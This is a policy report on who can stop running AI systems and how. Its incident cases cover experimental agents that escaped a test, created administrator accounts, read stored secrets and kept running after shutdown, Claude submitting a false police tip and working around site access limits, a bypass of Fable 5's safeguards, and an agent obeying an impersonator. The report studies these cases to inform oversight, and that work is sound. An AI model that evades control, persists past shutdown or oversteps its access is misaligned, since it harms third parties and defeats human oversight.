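Some of what the agents had created remained after the runs were ended on 19 July. Early on 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version that was receiving little traffic. Bengio and colleagues note that research is still needed on how to retire agents safely, including how to find their sub-agents, background tasks and credentials.

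OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions detects something concerning. If the teams it pages cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. Applied to the alert on 19 July, these limits would have required a pause by about 13:03, well before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI is also developing a way to end test runs automatically if nobody responds. Acting by default is easier to justify here than for the file server, because wrongly pausing a test usually loses only research time.

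### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

A stop can also come too late because the agent has already finished. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

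On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while it was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, so detecting and reporting the tip took 81 days.

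A faster off switch would have made no difference, because sending a form takes only a moment. A check before submission could have prevented the tip, and faster detection would have let Anthropic warn the police before anyone spent time on it. A false report can keep causing harm until someone corrects it, so detection time matters even if the agent stopped long ago. The exposure formula does not account for this continuing harm, because it would count the tip as a single action.

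Anthropic's automatic check for escape attempts might also have missed the tip if the task allowed the model to use live websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations after its investigation. This prevents a test from submitting another form to a real website, even if no monitor detects the mistake. However, the suspension makes the tests less realistic and doesn't cover Anthropic's internal use of Claude outside evaluations. The company with the file server could take a similar precaution by testing new response rules on a copy of its network, where a mistaken isolation would not disconnect the Singapore office.

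## Who may order an AI system stopped

Anthropic could suspend web access for its evaluations because it ran them. Hugging Face had no such control over the agents that entered its systems in July 2026. Even if it had known they were OpenAI's, it would have needed OpenAI's cooperation or a court order to stop them.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a system: what people can stop and how, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in deciding. The last question is easy to overlook. If the software isolates the file server at 2 a.m. over a false alert, a clerk in the Singapore office may know at once that her team was only moving files. But if the company lets only the security team dispute an isolation, her knowledge makes no difference until someone on that team wakes up.

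### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

Anyone may stop an escalator, because the danger is easy to see and stopping is usually safe. It is harder to get people to press the button when they should and leave it alone otherwise. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for fear of pranksters, and put up signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. The Massachusetts transit authority ran a campaign about the buttons after the death of the man trapped on one of its escalators in February 2026. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody pressed the stop button within about two minutes.

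A chemical plant needs stricter rules, because an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent. US regulations assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Under federal law, a worker who notices a danger may only refuse work that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him. After a refinery fire in 2012, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit to order one. A company running an AI system could copy this rule by letting any employee ask for a stop at any hour and requiring someone on duty to answer.

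On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 therefore required the guard of a stalled train to go back at least three quarters of a mile along the line and lay detonators, small charges that exploded under the wheels of the next train. That train's driver had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If he saw no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal, so the timeout default, in this report's terms, was to stop.

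Train passengers today can raise an alarm, but between stations it usually doesn't apply the brakes. The driver decides whether to halt there or continue to a platform, where people can get out safely. At Holland Park in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. Employees who ask for an AI system to be stopped likewise need to know that someone has received the request, or they may try something more dangerous.

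Railways also show why the person ordering a system stopped needs to know what depends on it running. In 2013, firefighters at Nantes, Quebec, following railway instructions, shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train. No other locomotive was running to supply the air brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

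### What stopped AI systems in recorded incidents

Perez drew his incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently coded the other 1,400. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. He resolved differences between the models' coding by rules he had fixed beforehand, and decided the hardest cases himself.

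In 972 incidents, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76 voluntarily, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops came from automatic cutoffs inside the system.

For each incident without a stop, the models also coded whether one had been possible. In 340 cases, someone could have used an existing stop. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but the legal authority or the technical means to make it was missing. The table divides these 632 cases by type of harm. Its last row counts the cases that involved agentic systems, which pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. These cases also appear in the rows above.

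| Incidents | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational harm, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems, any harm | 5 | 30 |

One of the legal gaps concerns COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, and switching it off would have been technically simple, but no institution existed to review and suspend it. An example of a technical gap is a security robot that could not detect danger in time and ran into a small child in a shopping mall.

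The 80 per cent figure doesn't mean that people failed to act in four cases out of five, because a withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop, and many harms, such as a car crash, are over in seconds. Incidents in which a stop prevented all harm are also less likely to be in the database. The models classified no incident as impossible to stop even in principle, which suggests that the threshold for calling a stop possible was low.

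The division between legal and technical gaps is even less certain. In about 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Nobody measured how often they agreed on which element was missing. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five.

One coding rule also favoured the legal explanation. Perez treated the spread of deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although he accepts that software can't reliably screen it out in advance. Without informational harms, legal gaps still outnumber technical ones by 270 to 76, but leaving them out doesn't fully remove the rule's effect because deepfake fraud can count as an economic harm.

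The evidence on AI agents is thin. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked a technical means of stopping, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and 6 were software agents. The finding that agents mostly lack such a means therefore applies more to vehicles and robots than to response software. Agentic systems were stopped in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic systems.

### What the law requires

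Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or be able to stop it. They are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, a Vietnamese law and a Californian one. None fully sets out how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, so the share with binding rules is somewhat lower than it would be among general AI laws.

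Only the EU, Vietnam and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system while it runs. The Californian law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for stopping an AI system between the provider, which supplies it, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that a human overseer can interrupt with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

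The Act as adopted in 2024 applied both duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer hold. The Act may not cover the manager's containment software, because its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure.

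Under these two articles, private companies decide whether to stop a system, and no public authority may press the stop button that Article 14 requires. National authorities can order a dangerous system off the market or disable its use, but through a separate procedure that gives the operator time to fix the problem. A deployer has to recognise the risk largely from the provider's instructions, and if it suspends its own use, the provider's other customers can still use the system.

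Korea comes closer to an emergency power. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". They must comply unless they have good cause. But the minister responsible may only recommend that developers build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to activate one that was never built. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every agency holds it and no particular institution prepares to use it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

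The United States has no federal law for stopping a running AI system. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents, but neither law lets the office that receives the report halt the model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill to create such a power, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the bill to the Hugging Face intrusion, though the sponsor's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Congress had not passed the bill when Perez wrote in October.

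The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order proportionate action after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The act would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the model's output, cut off all or particular users, and shut the system down.

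An order would take effect at once. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify this. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

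These provisions cover more of the process of stopping a system than most existing laws do, but the bill doesn't say when an order ends or what a company must prove before it restarts the system. Its definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that entered Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that the agents were no longer part of the test once they were on the open internet. The bill should specify whether the exclusion covers such agents, since this determines whether the best-known recent case would count as an incident.

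### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models, without a law written for the purpose. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later the government restricted both under export controls, which limit the technologies that may go to foreign countries or people.

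The times below come from Anthropic and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that it has bypassed the model's safeguards |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to an official |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source |
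| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The stop latency was about nine hours if the government had decided by 1 p.m., or a little over four and a half hours counted from the directive. The two accounts of the morning are compatible, but they give different impressions of how much warning Anthropic had. The 90-minute demand was apparently not backed by a legal order, since the directive arrived almost three hours after the demand's deadline.

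The directive covered foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the directive required licences to export the models or transfer them domestically, and set penalties for violations. Anthropic could have cut off fewer users with a more precise control, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the directive. It argued that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. Applying the same standard across the industry,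 it said, would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask.

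Officials disagreed, and one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity. But the executive order set up only voluntary testing and expressly avoided a licensing regime.

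The dispute is partly about whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added a detail missing from the company's first statement, that the model had also produced code showing how to exploit one flaw. It reported that every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took little from attackers who already knew the technique. The government's stronger argument is that a small hole in the safeguards may be a sign of larger ones, and that the model behind them was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic's tests of one technique can't rule out larger holes.

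Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Secretary said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

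The filter fixed the demonstrated problem but did not rule out a larger one. The 18 days may also have given officials time to strengthen their defences, the other reason they had cited. Neither side seems to have published conditions at the start for the models' return, so outsiders can't tell which of these changes the government considered necessary. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

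The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised this stop, because a user getting a model to produce forbidden code is not a loss of control or any other incident in the bill. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thinks the government needs the power to take such a model offline for a good reason, with some deference in an emergency. He found no good reason in this case, though he also thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

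### Wrongful stops

Wrongly stopping an AI system can harm companies that rely on it. If the company's containment software had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped analysing alerts at about 10 p.m. on a Friday, four hours before the intruder reached the file server. A company that depends on an outside model should therefore have a second model or a set of fixed rules ready to take over, and test the switch in advance.

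Regulators sometimes have to act before they know the cause of a danger. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, three days after a second fatal crash. Perez notes that the order set no date for the aircraft's return. The regulator lifted the order about 20 months later, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly.

A broad stop order is harder to defend if the systems it covers differ. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because officials had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and replaced it with another that had the same effect. Drilling permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

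Every copy of an AI model shares the same flaws, as with the 737 MAX. But one customer may use the model to draft letters while another lets it control a power station. A flaw in the model's judgement could justify stopping its use at the power station immediately while letting it continue to draft letters.

Outsiders can also cause a wrongful stop by impersonating someone who may order one. Perez describes an agent that took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match that of the agent's owner. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Each additional person allowed to order a stop is another person an attacker can impersonate, so the system has to check both who is giving the order and whether that person may give it.

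### Liability for stopping too late

The laws in Perez's survey rarely settle who is responsible if nobody stops a system in time. The easiest person to blame is whoever was watching it. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they don't really control. If a manager approves an isolation too late because the alert came without an explanation, punishing her won't make future alerts more informative.

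Liability also changes how people decide. Suppose a technician can isolate the file server at once or wait 20 minutes for the manager. With the earlier figures, acting at once has the lower expected loss if the alert has more than a one in three chance of being real. But if the company blames him three times as heavily for a wrongful isolation as for an equal loss from delay, he will protect himself by waiting unless the chance exceeds 60 per cent. When the chance is between one in three and 60 per cent, he will therefore wait even though waiting has the higher expected loss for the company.

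A fairer rule would protect anyone who orders a stop in good faith on reasonable evidence, and hold the company liable if it failed to provide a working stop or enough information to use it. The US markets regulator took a similar approach when it penalised Knight Capital for inadequate controls on its trading software. The protection should not cover someone who stops a system as a prank or ignores clear evidence that stopping it is dangerous. London's railway byelaws similarly impose fines on people who set off an emergency system "without reasonable cause".

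### Operators, companies or governments

The people operating a system can usually act fastest, and they know what depends on it. They may also be the least willing to stop it, because they are responsible for the work that would be interrupted. OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping a suspicious test run in June 2026, less than two weeks before its agents reached the open internet. Operators should therefore have the right to stop a system, but others should have it too.

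The company that runs a model can stop it for all customers and usually knows more about it than any regulator does, but it loses revenue by stopping it. A developer that judges its own model safe may be right, and Anthropic's tests suggest that Anthropic was right about the reported bypass. Other people still have reason to want an independent check.

A government has less commercial interest than the company in keeping the model running, though it may have political interests. However, it acts slowly. In June 2026, officials cut off access about a day after Amazon's first call, while the agents in the Argentine intrusion changed tactics in 29 seconds. Officials can't be the first to respond to an attack that fast. Government power is more useful when a danger lasts for days and the company refuses to act, or when several companies have to act together.

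Because an agent's program, its model and the services it uses often run on different companies' computers, Perez would require each company to maintain a way to stop the part it controls. He would also let a government agency order cloud providers and other infrastructure companies to interrupt a particular activity to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users, state the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that the order was necessary. Companies could obtain a prompt review of an order.

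In June, the expiry rule would have required the government to publicly justify each further week it kept the controls in place. But if officials missed a deadline, the controls would lapse even while a real danger continued.

Some researchers would reverse that default by building processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorisation. This would help if an agent had blocked every other way of stopping it. But a missed renewal could also shut down harmless systems, including the software keeping an intruder off the company's file server.
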